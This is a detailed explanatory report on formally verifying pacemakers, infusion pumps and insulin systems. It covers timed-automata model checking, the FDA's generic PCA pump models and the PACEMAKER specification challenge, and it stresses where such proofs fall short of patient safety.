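# Formal verification of pacemakers, infusion pumps and other devices that treat patients automatically

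## Devices that sense and treat a patient, and what it means to verify one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or a computer search of every case, to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied it to medical devices that treat people with little or no human intervention. Most of that work concerns pacemakers, infusion pumps and systems that dose insulin automatically.

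A pacemaker is an implant with wires, called leads, that run through the veins into the heart. The leads pick up the heart's electrical activity, and when an expected beat does not arrive, the device delivers a small electrical pulse to trigger one. Jiang and Mangharam (2015), in *High-Confidence Medical Device Software Development*, estimate that about 3 million people have pacemakers and that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator contains 80,000 to 100,000 lines of software. An infusion pump pushes a drug or fluid into the body at a rate that a clinician programs. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, joins a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose from the sensor's readings. Current systems still need the wearer to announce meals and exercise (Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). A feasibility trial in 24 adults suggests that a newer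 algorithm may keep glucose on target without meal announcements (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

### The heartbeat, drugs and glucose

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles. A beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue at the top of the right atrium that fires at regular intervals. Its signal spreads over the atria, which contract and push blood into the ventricles. The atrioventricular node delays the signal long enough for the ventricles to fill. Fast fibres then carry it through both ventricles, which contract almost together and pump the blood out. After each activation, the tissue needs time to recover, called the refractory period, before it can respond again.

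Bradycardia is a heart rhythm too slow to supply the body with enough blood. It occurs when the sinoatrial node fails to fire, or when its signal is blocked or delayed on the way to the ventricles. Tachycardia is a rhythm too fast for the heart to pump efficiently. A pacemaker treats only bradycardia, because it can add beats but not remove them.

For drugs, the simplest description treats the body as one well-mixed container:

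dC/dt = R/V − k·C, with k = CL/V

Here C is the concentration of the drug in the blood, R the infusion rate, V the volume in which the drug appears to dissolve, and CL the clearance, the volume of blood that the body frees of drug per minute. A constant infusion brings the concentration towards R/CL. When the infusion stops, the concentration falls as C(t) = C₀·e^(−kt), where k = CL/V. The half-life, the time the concentration takes to halve, is ln 2/k, or about 0.69·V/CL.

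Equations of this kind make up a pharmacokinetic model. One container is rarely enough for anaesthetic drugs. Billard (2015), in *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, describes the usual two or three compartments. The drug enters a central compartment, moves into tissues such as muscle and fat at different speeds, and returns when the infusion ends, so the concentration takes longer to halve after a longer infusion. The effect also lags behind the blood concentration, since these drugs act mostly in the brain. A controller that raises the dose until the effect appears can therefore give too much.

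Insulin poses the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. It lowers blood glucose, and in type 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids within hours or days and damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Too much insulin lowers glucose until the brain runs short of fuel, which can quickly cause confusion, seizures, coma or death. Insulin that a pump has put under the skin keeps working for hours, and the pump cannot remove it.

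### Plant, controller and specification

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, and the controller is the part that reads the sensors and sets the output. For a pacemaker, the plant is the heart and the controller is the software in the implant. On a hospital ward, the controller is usually a person. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe caregivers as the controllers, monitors and pumps as their sensors and actuators, and patients as the plants.

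An ordinary infusion pump runs in open loop. It delivers what somebody programmed, regardless of the patient's condition, until somebody intervenes. Pacemakers and automated insulin systems run in closed loop. Each output affects the patient, and the device senses the result as its next input.

A safety specification states precisely what must never happen or must always happen. It can concern the device alone or the patient, and a device can easily meet its own specification while the patient is harmed. Jiang and Mangharam illustrate this with a car. People want the car not to hit objects, but engineers build a rule such as "brake if the speed is above x and the distance is below y", and a car that follows this rule can still hit somebody who steps out right in front of it. Pumps for patient-controlled analgesia, in which the patient presses a button for a dose of opioid, have caused harm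 in a similar way. The software caps the number of doses, but Lee and colleagues list overdoses that happened because staff overestimated what the patient could tolerate, loaded the wrong concentration, or programmed the pump wrongly, or because somebody else pressed the button. In each case the pump may have worked exactly as programmed.

A closed-loop device can cause harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues analyse a pacemaker that senses both an atrium and a ventricle in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*. If no ventricular beat comes within 150 milliseconds of an atrial beat, the device paces the ventricle, copying the signal's natural path from atria to ventricles. In some hearts, however, the signal can also travel backwards. If a ventricular beat comes early and its signal runs up to the atria, the device registers an atrial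 beat, waits 150 milliseconds and paces the ventricle. The signal from that paced beat runs back up to the atria, and the cycle repeats. This condition, called endless loop tachycardia, can drive the ventricles to the fastest rate the device permits, which was 150 beats a minute with the settings in that study.

At every step the pacemaker follows its specification. It also passes an open-loop test, which feeds in recorded atrial beats and checks for the right pulses, because the pulses cannot cause the next atrial beat in a recording. According to Jiang and Mangharam, the original hazard analysis did not include this mechanism, which was discovered only after the devices were on the market. To find it earlier, engineers would have needed to analyse the device and a heart together.

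### Model checking with a pacing timer

Model checking does this with a program that explores every reachable state of a model and either confirms that the specification holds in all of them or returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the specification. Pacemaker software reacts mainly to the timing of events, so researchers often describe it with timed automata, which are state machines with real-valued clocks that constrain when the machine may or must change state.

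A very small pacing timer needs two states, Refractory and Waiting, and one clock x. Each ventricular beat or pulse puts the timer into Refractory and resets x to 0. The timer then ignores the lead for 150 milliseconds to filter out noise. At x = 150 it moves to Waiting without resetting x. If the lead then senses a beat, the timer returns to Refractory. If x reaches 1,000 first, the timer must deliver a pulse, which also returns it to Refractory. Both numbers come from the settings that Jiang and colleagues used, though their full model has several more timers. The specification is that the gap between ventricular events never exceeds 1,000 milliseconds, or at least 60 beats a minute.

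The checker also needs a model of the heart. The crudest one can produce a beat at any moment, or never. A clock takes infinitely many values, so the checker cannot list states one at a time. Tools such as UPPAAL, which Jiang and colleagues used, work with ranges of values instead. One entry in the search is "Refractory, with x between 0 and 150", which leads only to "Waiting, with x between 150 and 1,000". From there, a beat or a pulse leads back to the first entry, so the search ends. Because x stays at or below 1,000 in both entries, the checker has proved that x never exceeds 1,000 in the model.

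Suppose a programmer also resets the clock on leaving Refractory, which is an easy mistake to make. A separate clock that measures the gap would expose the error, and the checker would return a counterexample such as a beat at 0, a clock restart at 150, no further beat, and a pulse at 1,150. Engineers value this output because it shows them where to look.

The heart in this example can do things that no heart can, such as beat twice within one millisecond. That is deliberate. It is an over-approximation, a model that allows at least every behaviour of the real system and usually more. Write H for a detailed heart model, H′ for a looser one that allows everything H allows, P for the pacemaker, and ‖ for running two models together. For specifications that must hold on every run:

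if H′ ‖ P satisfies the specification, then H ‖ P satisfies it too.

One proof against a loose model therefore covers every heart whose behaviour the model allows, including hearts nobody has examined. But a counterexample found with H′ may depend on behaviour that no patient could show, so somebody has to check it against a more concrete model, as *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) also points out. Refinement means replacing the loose model with a more detailed one that allows only behaviours the loose model already allowed.

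### What the proof covers

A proof of this kind is about the model, and it applies to patients only as far as its assumptions hold. The timer proof, for instance, assumes that every pulse produces a heartbeat. If a pulse fails to make the heart muscle contract, the specification still holds in the model even though the patient's heart has not beaten.

Endless loop tachycardia is a clearer example. Jiang and colleagues restricted their heart model to healthy rates, so that any racing would have to come from the pacemaker, and used a model checker to search for a run containing the loop. It found none, because atrial beats in the model arose only in the atria and nothing could carry a signal backwards. The loop appeared once they added a component that conducted in both directions, and disappeared again when they added an algorithm of the kind manufacturers use to break it. The first result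 was correct for its model but would have been wrong as a claim about patients, and nothing in the proof showed that the model was missing backward conduction.

Other assumptions are easier to overlook because they concern hardware. Jiang and Mangharam simulated a ventricular lead that picks up the pulse meant for the atrium. The device registers the pulse as a ventricular beat and withholds the next ventricular pulse, which is dangerous in a patient whose own signals no longer reach the ventricles. Their timed automata could not represent this fault, so they tested for it on a more detailed heart model. The programmed settings also matter. The 2012 analysis of the full pacemaker covered a single set of values because checking all combinations was infeasible.

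The loosest possible patient model is enough to verify a pacing timer, because the timer's specification is about pulses that the device controls. It fails for insulin. If the model lets glucose fall at any moment for no reason, no controller can keep it above a safe level, and the checker will reject every controller, good or bad. The model therefore has to include assumptions about how bodies respond, and any of them can be wrong. *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, by Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, describes the biggest challenge as building a patient model that is detailed enough to express the medical requirement and general enough to cover every input that the device may meet.

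The US FDA's non-binding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses "verification" for showing that a device meets its specifications and "validation" for showing that the specified design meets users' needs. It also recommends that manufacturers explain the assumptions in a patient model and compare the model's predictions with data that were not used to build it.

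### Patients differ, and each patient changes

Published models of the same drug can disagree substantially. Billard tabulates several for the anaesthetic propofol. For a man of 77 kilograms and 177 centimetres with 59 kilograms of lean mass, the central compartment has a volume of 17.6 litres in one model and 4.3 litres in another, so the second predicts a concentration about four times as high right after a rapid injection. Billard notes that such models are least accurate in the first minutes, because they assume that the drug mixes instantly. A dosing rule proved safe with one of these models may be unsafe with the other.

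Some of the spread reflects real differences between people. In the model with the smaller central volume, the next compartment holds about 28 litres at age 30 and about 8 at age 80. Some pumps use a pharmacokinetic model to compute the infusion rate needed to reach a concentration that the anaesthetist chooses, without measuring the concentration. But one formula for lean mass, which several models need, came from moderately obese people, and in very obese patients it leads to too much propofol or too little of the opioid remifentanil. Manufacturers responded by capping the body mass index that the pumps accept at 42 for men and 35 for women.

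The other kind of variation happens inside one person. The FDA guidance lists disease progression, changing sensitivity to a drug and daily rhythms, and it counts meals and changes of position among the disturbances. The same dose of insulin can have a different effect in the morning than at night, and a heart that conducted normally when the surgeon implanted the pacemaker may develop a block years later. A proof that covers a range of parameter values, each held fixed for the whole run, accounts for differences between patients. To cover a patient whose parameters change during the run, the model must let them change. Later work on guarantees for every patient, or for most, has to address both kinds of variation.

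Aircraft and cars pose less of this problem because people designed the plant. Engineers have the drawings, know the masses and tolerances, can take a vehicle apart to measure it, and can replace a worn part with one that meets the original specification. Carmakers still have to deal with widely varying roads, weather and other drivers, but they understand well how the car itself responds to its brakes. Jiang and Mangharam write that variability between humans is orders of magnitude greater than between two cars from the same assembly line, and that physiology is far less well understood than any vehicle.

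## 2003–2013: Generic infusion pump models at the FDA

Many requirements for an infusion pump, like those for a pacing timer, concern only the device. For example, a pump must stop when air gets into the tubing, whoever the patient is. Researchers could therefore start working on pumps without a good model of the body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the country, took an interest because pumps kept failing.

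### Recalls, and a review done on paper

According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), manufacturers carried out 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 through 2009. Fourteen were Class I, meaning a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death, and 70 were Class II, meaning reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm. In the same years the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with pumps. A report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, and user error explains some reports, but the FDA linked many to poor design and engineering, across manufacturers and pump types. One pump sometimes registered a single keystroke as several, a fault known as key bounce, so a rate typed as 10 could become 100. Other pumps failed to sound an alarm, or left unclear whether the nurse should enter a weight in pounds or kilograms.

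The agency's review had little chance of catching such faults. Pumps normally reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is at least as safe and effective as one already on sale. *Verification of interactive software for medical devices* (Masci, Curzon and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 5,000 devices a year need this clearance. The agency has 90 days for each and decides from documents, typically tens of thousands of pages, without examining the device. Software review concentrated on how the manufacturer had developed and tested the software, and the FDA concedes that the development process gives only indirect insight into the result. Manufacturers also introduced defects when they changed software already on the market. *An Approach to Reviewing Software in Medical Devices* (Jetley, Iyer and Jones) cites a set of 242 recalls from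 1992 to 1998, of which 192 came from such defects.

In April 2010 the FDA launched its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative. It published draft guidance asking manufacturers for more engineering detail, and it offered to check their code with static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program. It also pointed manufacturers to open pump models that its software laboratory had been building with outside researchers.

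### A reference model from the regulator

Jetley and colleagues had proposed the idea behind those models some years earlier. Manufacturers avoided formal methods because building a model took a lot of work and a small mistake could waste weeks. So the regulator would build one model for a whole type of pump, verify it, and publish it with a suite of tests. Some tests would describe behaviour that every pump must show, others good practice, and others things that must never happen. A manufacturer could extend the model or simply run the tests.

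They tried this on a draft specification for a patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump that the FDA was developing. It had 292 situations, such as "switched on, idle and alarming", and 21 possible events, such as a button press or a malfunction. Their tools checked whether the pump could reach every situation, whether it could get stuck, and whether a malfunction always set off the alarm. They found 46 errors, rated five of them safety-critical, and found the same errors in the 20,000 lines of prototype code. Forty of the 46 were gaps in the probabilities that the specification attached to events.

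These mistakes were in the regulator's own draft, and anyone who built on it would have inherited them, which is a good reason to verify a reference model before publishing it. They are weaker evidence that the method finds faults in commercial pumps, because Jetley and colleagues had no commercial code to try it on. They also judged the model too abstract for manufacturers to use as more than a high-level design. It represented each dose only as "correct" or "incorrect", not as the number a nurse would enter.

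### From a hazard to a formal property

The FDA's laboratory and the University of Pennsylvania went further in the Generic Infusion Pump project. In *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*, Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007) diagrammed the pump and its surroundings, listed what could go wrong with each part, and added hazards from published evaluations and safety standards. They used these hazards and talks with hospital staff to write plain-English requirements in three layers, covering all pumps, small-volume pumps and PCA pumps. Then they modeled the pump as several state machines that exchange signals, including a user interface, a pump controller and a handler for each alarm, and translated this model into the input language of UPPAAL.

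One top-level requirement reads "The pump must not pump air bubbles into the patient". A sensor can detect a bubble, but the motor needs time to stop, so Arney and colleagues set a limit on that time:

T_stop < V_tubing / (S_pump + T_pump · S_pump)

V_tubing is the tubing's volume, S_pump is the pump's highest speed, and T_pump is the tolerance on that speed. Suppose the thinnest tubing holds 0.5 millilitres and the pump can run at 1,000 millilitres an hour, with a tolerance of 10%. The pump then has about 1.6 seconds (0.5/1,100 of an hour) before a bubble could reach the patient.

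The formal property is:

□ (S_air > L_air ⇒ air alarm active ∧ pump speed = 0)

The box means "in every reachable state", S_air is the sensor reading and L_air is its limit. Read strictly, the formula allows no delay between the reading and the stop, so a companion property limits the time from alarm to stop. Translation into logic can also drop part of a requirement. For a blocked tube, the English version requires the alarm to sound and the pump to stop, but the formula printed beside it includes only the alarm, so a pump that sounded the alarm and kept running would satisfy the formula.

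Other checks need no medical knowledge. Each transition out of a state has a guard, a condition that must hold before the machine can take that transition. If two guards can hold at once, the pump could respond to the same event in two ways, so Arney and colleagues used a logic solver to show that no two guards on transitions out of the same state can both be true. They also checked that at least one guard always holds, so that the machine always has a next step.

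The last stage generates tests from the model. Each test follows one path through the model and lists the inputs that drive a pump along it and the expected outputs. The full set aims to enter every state at least once. A regulator can run the tests on a finished pump without seeing the code. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than a proof because they cover only the chosen paths. In 2007 the team had not yet tried them on a real pump.

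### The generic PCA pump

Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2009) published the hazards and informal requirements as a separate report, and the FDA released a fuller model of a PCA pump with 97 safety requirements. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) translated the FDA's model by hand into timed automata with more than 50 states and 100 transitions. The environment in their model could send any input at any moment, so a proof covers every order in which people press buttons or hardware fails. The team also generated code from the model and ran it on pump hardware.

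They could verify only 20 of the 97 requirements:

| Number | What Kim and colleagues could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Verify on the model | Alert if somebody leaves the pump paused too long |
| 23 | Write as a formula, but the model lacked the detail to check it | Recalculate the remaining drug at the start of each extra dose |
| 31 | Check only on the finished pump | The nurse can program the flow rate of an extra dose |
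| 23 | Neither, because the wording was vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | Interruptions at low flow "should be minimal" |

All 20 properties held, but only after Kim and colleagues added states and transitions. For example, the FDA's model had no timeout for a nurse who stops halfway through entering a prescription. The team does not call this an error, because the missing alert might have belonged to the user interface, which they did not model.

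Take the requirement that somebody who leaves the pump paused for longer than t minutes must get an alert. With a clock x, it becomes:

(infusion paused ∧ x > t) ⇝ pause alarm

The arrow means that whenever the left side becomes true, the right side eventually follows. It sets no deadline, so an alarm that sounds an hour late would satisfy the formula. Another requirement says "No normal bolus doses should be administered when the pump is alarming", where a bolus is an extra dose that the patient requests. The formula that Kim and colleagues print for it rules out a bolus only during the alarm for an unknown drug. A person still has to compare each formula with its sentence, because a model checker cannot do that.

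### Keys, menus and numbers

Almost half of the 97 requirements concern the user interface. Masci and colleagues checked this part on a commercial PCA pump, the B. Braun Perfusor Space, using a reverse-engineered model of how it responds to its keys. One requirement reads "Clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump shall require confirmation". The word "and" could mean both actions together, either one, or one after the other. The researchers asked the FDA, which chose "either":

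(clearing ∨ resetting) ⇒ confirmation

Next they had to define each term for this pump. Resetting, for instance, included holding down the power key, which starts a three-second countdown that counts as the confirmation. They used PVS, a theorem prover that may need a person to guide the proof, to show that the requirement holds when the pump starts and that every key press preserves it. The first attempt failed because the model allowed impossible states, such as infusing while switched off, and the proof succeeded once they excluded those states. It does not address whether nurses dismiss the confirmation screen out of habit. They describe this one requirement in full and report no fault in the pump.

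Harrison, Masci and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of User Interface Software*, found faults when they applied similar methods to the Alaris GP, a general-purpose hospital pump. The FDA's requirements call for at least two steps to change a setting. The pump met this requirement for volume and time but not for the infusion rate, which a single key press can change unless the nurse has locked it. The confirm key also behaved inconsistently. In one mode, it did not store the volume until the nurse had also entered the time.

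One fault was in the arrow keys, which change the rate by 0.1 below 100 and by 1 from 100 upwards. Pressing up at 99.9 gives 100, but pressing down then gives 99. A nurse who presses up by mistake and then presses down to undo it ends up with an unintended rate, though the difference is under 1%. Later software for the pump fixed the problem.

Harrison and colleagues' model checker took about 90 minutes even when rates and volumes could only be whole numbers from 0 to 7, so they switched to the theorem prover PVS for number entry. Using PVS, they also found that two different modes showed the same top line on the screen. They set this aside because they judged that nurses would notice the differences in the rest of the display.

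The FDA's list of requirements also had gaps in its coverage of the user interface. Masci, Ayoub and colleagues (2013), in *Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype*, designed an interface for the generic pump and verified its data entry against five of the requirements. They pointed out that the 97 requirements came from a hazard analysis of the controller, and that nobody had done one for the interface. For example, the list had no rule against entering a number with two decimal points, or against displaying 1.0, which a tired reader can mistake for 10.

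Others have written new requirements or adapted the old ones. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) is an openly licensed specification for the same kind of device, and other groups can verify their designs against it.

*Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025), a master's dissertation at Swansea University, adapts the generic hazards and requirements to the T34, a portable syringe driver often used to deliver drugs over 24 hours in palliative care. SPARK Ada is a programming language whose tools can prove that code meets conditions written into it. Jean built a simulated T34 and added such conditions to parts of the code, including the flow rate. The proofs apply to the simulation, not to the manufacturer's software. Jean also describes a fault in the real device, a screen that reads "Check Syringe" above "Loaded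 Correctly", which was found by looking at the device.

### Hazards that the models miss

The generic models only partly address errors in programming a pump. A model checker can prove that a pump always compares the dose with limits stored in a drug library and asks for confirmation when it falls outside them, but a wrong dose within the limits still passes. In the model that Kim and colleagues verified, the user also decides the outcome of the drug check, so every property still holds if a nurse confirms the wrong vial. A model that treats each key press as one event could miss key bounce, in which a single press registers more than once.

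The proof for air in the line shows only that the pump stops when the sensor reports air. It cannot cover a bubble that the sensor misses. Free flow is even harder to cover. It happens when the tubing comes loose from the pumping mechanism and gravity empties the bag into the patient. A model that represents a stopped pump as a speed of zero would miss this flow, and protection has to come from a mechanical clamp.

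These models almost entirely leave out the patient. Arney and colleagues included a simple one in 2007, which tracks a drug level and presses the button for an extra dose when the level drops below a pain threshold. The modeled patient uses up the drug faster than the background infusion supplies it, so the level always falls without extra doses. This excludes patients in whom the background infusion alone builds up to a dangerous concentration. The paper's properties define "overdose" as exceeding the programmed limits, which may be too high for a frail patient. Researchers later tried to address this problem by adding an oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, and a supervisor that can stop the pump.

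Even the alarm rules depend on the patient. Arney and colleagues suggest ranking the air alarm above the blockage alarm, since a blockage "may be only an inconvenience". That is a reasonable assumption for a painkiller, but not for a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, where stopping the pump would also be an unsafe response.

### Guidance, recalls and adoption

Unlike the reference model, the FDA's final guidance asks each manufacturer for a safety assurance case, which RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, describes as a claim about the device, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument. A formal proof could serve as evidence. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, manufacturers in a pilot with 30 submissions took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps were cleared and fewer applicants withdrew. The agency also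 inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers, starting in November 2011, and reports that its inspection findings have improved since.

Pump recalls continued. In December 2021 Baxter recalled more than 277,000 pumps over a faulty alarm system, after three deaths and 51 serious injuries that may have involved the flaw, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. The generic models describe alarm behaviour. But the same article cites a specialist at ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical equipment, who worried most about mechanical problems, and a proof about software cannot rule out faults such as a cracked pump.

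In 2026 the FDA's website still listed the Generic Infusion Pump project as ongoing. The newest paper on its research page dates from 2014, and the page lists the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering as partners but no manufacturer that uses the models. According to the page, manufacturers increasingly use static analysis, which works on their existing code and needs no separate model. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2017 that formal tools were still not a routine part of device development. Jean adds that companies keep their designs secret and that there are few implementations of the generic models to copy.

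## 2007–2014: The pacemaker challenge

The pacemaker requirements came from a manufacturer, whereas those for the generic infusion pump came from a regulator. At FM2006, a conference on formal methods, the computer scientist Jim Woodcock asked for an industrial problem on which researchers could try their techniques. Boston Scientific responded in January 2007 with the 35-page *PACEMAKER System Specification*. Its principal author, Brian Larson, gives this account in *Formal semantics for the PACEMAKER system specification* (2014). *The Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems* (Wassyng, Lawford and Hatcliff, 2013) describes the document as sanitised requirements for a ten-year-old pacemaker. On the document's first page, the company disclaims safety, efficacy and any use in a product.

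The Software Quality Research Laboratory (SQRL) at McMaster University in Canada managed the challenge. Entrants could submit complete pacemaker software for a specified microcontroller, a formal version of the requirements alone, or anything in between, according to SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*. The laboratory also planned to simulate licensing, partly to compare entries more objectively. The challenge was part of a wider programme that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had proposed in 2005, in which researchers would build a useful body of verified software.

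### Pacing modes and timing

The specification has 18 pacing modes, each with a code of three or four letters. The first letter gives the chambers the device paces, and the second gives the chambers it senses: A for atrium, V for ventricle, D for both and O for neither. The third gives the response to a sensed beat. I means the device withholds the pulse it was about to deliver, and T means it immediately delivers one in the same chamber. D means an atrial beat leads to a ventricular pulse after a delay, unless the ventricle beats first. O means no response. A final R means the pacing rate rises with the patient's movement, which an accelerometer measures. The small timer verified earlier in this report is a VVI device, and an AOO device paces the atria at a fixed rate whatever the heart does.

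DDD is the factory setting. These are its main time limits:

| Setting | Nominal value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate limit | 60 per minute (1,000 ms) | Longest wait after a ventricular beat or pulse before the device paces the ventricle |
| Upper rate limit | 120 per minute (500 ms) | Shortest time from a ventricular beat or pulse to the next ventricular pulse |
| AV delay | 150 ms | Time from an atrial beat or pulse to the ventricular pulse |
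| PVARP (post-ventricular atrial refractory period) | 250 ms | Time after a ventricular beat or pulse in which atrial beats have no effect |
| Ventricular refractory period | 320 ms | Time after a ventricular beat or pulse in which further ventricular beats have no effect |

The pacemaker times each cycle from a ventricular beat. It ignores the atria for the first 250 ms. If it then senses no atrial beat, it paces the atria at 850 ms, which leaves 150 ms for the AV delay, and paces the ventricles at 1,000 ms. If it senses an atrial beat at 600 ms, it paces the ventricles at 750 ms. In both cases, it paces the ventricles only if they have not already beaten.

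If an atrial beat occurs at 300 ms, the AV delay ends at 450 ms, but the upper rate limit forbids a ventricular pulse before 500 ms. The specification is not explicit about whether the device should postpone the pulse or skip it, though pacemakers usually postpone it.

When the atria beat very fast, the device follows only some of their beats. After following one, it ignores the atria for 400 ms. It paces the ventricles 150 ms into this period, at the end of the AV delay. If the atria beat every 350 ms, or about 171 times a minute, the device follows the beat at 0 ms and paces the ventricles at 150 ms. It ignores the atrial beat at 350 ms, follows the one at 700 ms and paces the ventricles again at 850 ms. The ventricles therefore beat about 86 times a minute, half as often as the atria.

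At atrial intervals between 400 and 500 ms, the upper rate limit also matters. If the atrium beats every 460 ms, a device that postpones its pulses paces the ventricle at 150, 650 and 1,150 ms, each time a little longer after the atrial beat. The fourth atrial beat, at 1,380 ms, falls inside the PVARP that ends at 1,400 ms, so the device ignores it and the pattern starts again, with the device following three atrial beats in four.

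The PVARP also guards against endless loop tachycardia, because the device ignores a signal that travels back to the atria within 250 ms. A slower signal can still start the loop. The device can lengthen the PVARP after a premature ventricular beat, but this option is off by default. Boston Scientific also warns against some atrial-tracking modes in patients whose slow backward conduction causes a loop that reprogramming cannot control.

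Such options complicate even the simplest proof. With hysteresis, another option, the device waits longer after a natural beat to give the heart a chance to keep beating by itself. The rule that the gap between ventricular events never exceeds 1,000 ms then no longer applies. A proof for the nominal values covers only one of the roughly 50 million combinations that the five settings in the table alone allow, although some of these make no sense, such as those with an upper limit below the lower one.

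### Gaps in the English

The rule for atrial tachycardia is the clearest case of a requirement that reads well but cannot work as written. When the atria beat too fast for long enough, the device should stop following them, switch to VVIR mode and let the pacing rate fall to the lower limit. It should therefore detect when the tachycardia starts and stops, but the rule defines both in nearly the same way. The tachycardia starts when the intervals between atrial beats are "predominately, but not exclusively, faster than URL", the upper rate limit, and stops when they are "mostly, but not exclusively, faster than URL".

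Let f be the share of recent atrial intervals shorter than 500 ms. A literal translation is:

start: ½ < f < 1

stop: ½ < f < 1

After detecting the start of a tachycardia, the device waits a programmed number of heartbeats, nominally 20, before it switches mode. It must cancel the wait immediately if the tachycardia ends. Taken literally, the rules cancel the wait for any rhythm that starts it, so the device would never switch. If every interval is short, which is the clearest case of tachycardia, f equals 1 and neither rule applies. The author presumably meant "slower" in the second rule.

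Even with that word corrected, somebody writing a program still has to choose how many intervals to examine and how many of them must be fast. The only guidance in the specification is that the detection period should be short enough not to delay treatment and long enough that a few odd beats do not change the result. Luu, Zheng and Quan left the atrial tachycardia response out of their model in *Modeling and Verification of Safety Critical Systems* because they found the description unclear.

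Leemans and Amálio, in *Modelling a Cardiac Pacemaker Visually and Formally*, found many omissions, ambiguities and inconsistencies in the specification and often turned to the cardiology literature to settle them. That is a sensible way to get a complete model, but two groups that rely on different textbooks may end up verifying different pacemakers. Larson, the specification's principal author, addressed this in a 2014 paper by writing the timing rules as logical formulas, based on what he understood the specification to mean. By then, seven years after the specification, most of the other formal versions already existed.

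### The formal versions

The groups chose different notations. Macedo, Larsen and Fitzgerald (2008), in *Incremental Development of a Distributed Real-Time Model of a Cardiac Pacing System*, used VDM, in which a model can often run like a program. Gomes and Oliveira (2009), in *Formal Specification of a Cardiac Pacing System*, used Z, which describes a system by its possible states and the operations that change them. Two groups used Event-B, in which a model is refined in stages and a tool lists what must be proved at each one. Dominique Méry and Neeraj Kumar Singh covered devices with two leads in their *Technical Report on Formal Development of Two-Electrode Cardiac Pacing System*, and Poppleton and Rezazadeh wrote *Modelling the Pacemaker in Event-B*. Luu and colleagues used PAT, a model checker they had helped to build, and Leemans and Amálio drew their model as diagrams in the language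 VCL.

| Version | Covered | Established | Left out or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDM, Macedo and colleagues | Eight modes, in a series of models from abstract to distributed | Correct behaviour in chosen test scenarios | Proof, including proof that each model respects the one before |
| Z, Gomes and Oliveira | Pulse generator, sensors, timing and battery | A valid starting state exists and every operation always has a defined result | Whether these proofs guarantee pulses on time |
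| Event-B, *Technical Report on Formal Development of Two-Electrode Cardiac Pacing System* | Modes that use two leads | Each stage is consistent with the one before | Whether the formulas match what a patient needs |
| Event-B, Poppleton and Rezazadeh | Five modes | A shared structure that several modes can reuse | The remaining modes |
| PAT, Luu and colleagues | All 18 modes | Five kinds of property, by exhaustive search | Atrial tachycardia response |
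| VCL, Leemans and Amálio | All functions in the specification | A complete model from which a tool can generate Z | Validation, then still under way |
| Logical formulas, *Formal semantics for the PACEMAKER system specification* | Timing | The author's definition of correct behaviour | A proof for any particular device |

Poppleton and Rezazadeh made the assessments of the Z and VDM work. Luu and colleagues go further, crediting the Z work with a proof that the formal version satisfies the informal requirements. But as with the pump requirements, only a person can judge whether the formulas match the English.

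Event-B gives the clearest example of refinement in practice. Poppleton and Rezazadeh start with three states, Refractory, Monitoring and Pacing. From Monitoring the model may either pace or return to Refractory, and nothing yet determines which. The next stage adds sensing of natural beats, so a sensed beat leads back to Refractory and the device paces only if it has sensed none. The stage after that adds the clock, with a "refractory period" and an "alert period" that don't yet have values. Filling in atrial values gives AAI and ventricular values gives VVI, so the developer need not build the second mode from scratch.

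Méry and Singh, in *Ideal Mode Selection of a Cardiac Pacing System*, applied the same method to the medical question of which mode suits each diagnosis. For a block between atria and ventricles, their model selects DDD, allows VDD as an alternative and forbids AAI, which paces only the atria and so cannot help when the signal fails to reach the ventricles. The tool produced 161 statements to prove, of which it proved 144 automatically and 17 with the researchers' guidance. The proofs show that the model never selects a forbidden mode for any of its diagnoses. But the list of suitable modes comes from the cardiology literature, and the model takes the diagnosis as given, so the proofs do not rule out the wrong mode when the diagnosis is wrong.

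### A property that accepts the wrong device

The PAT model covers the most modes and also shows how a successful check can mislead. For each mode, Luu and colleagues checked that the device never gets stuck, respects the rate limits and observes the refractory periods. They also checked the AV delay and the response to activity in the modes that have them. Each search visited up to about 286,000 states and took less than 40 seconds, and every property held.

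In their printed VVI model, however, a sensed ventricular beat makes the device pace the ventricle immediately. The specification calls that triggered pacing, or VVT, whereas a VVI device should withhold the pulse. The check did not catch the difference because the rate property covers only ventricular pulses and requires each to come 500 to 1,000 ms after the last. A correct VVI device would violate this property if it delivered one pulse and then withheld the next because the heart had beaten by itself, since its pulses would then be more than 1,000 ms apart. If "pulse" in the model is read as "any ventricular beat, natural or paced", the rate property makes sense, but it does not distinguish a device that withholds its pulse from one that delivers it.

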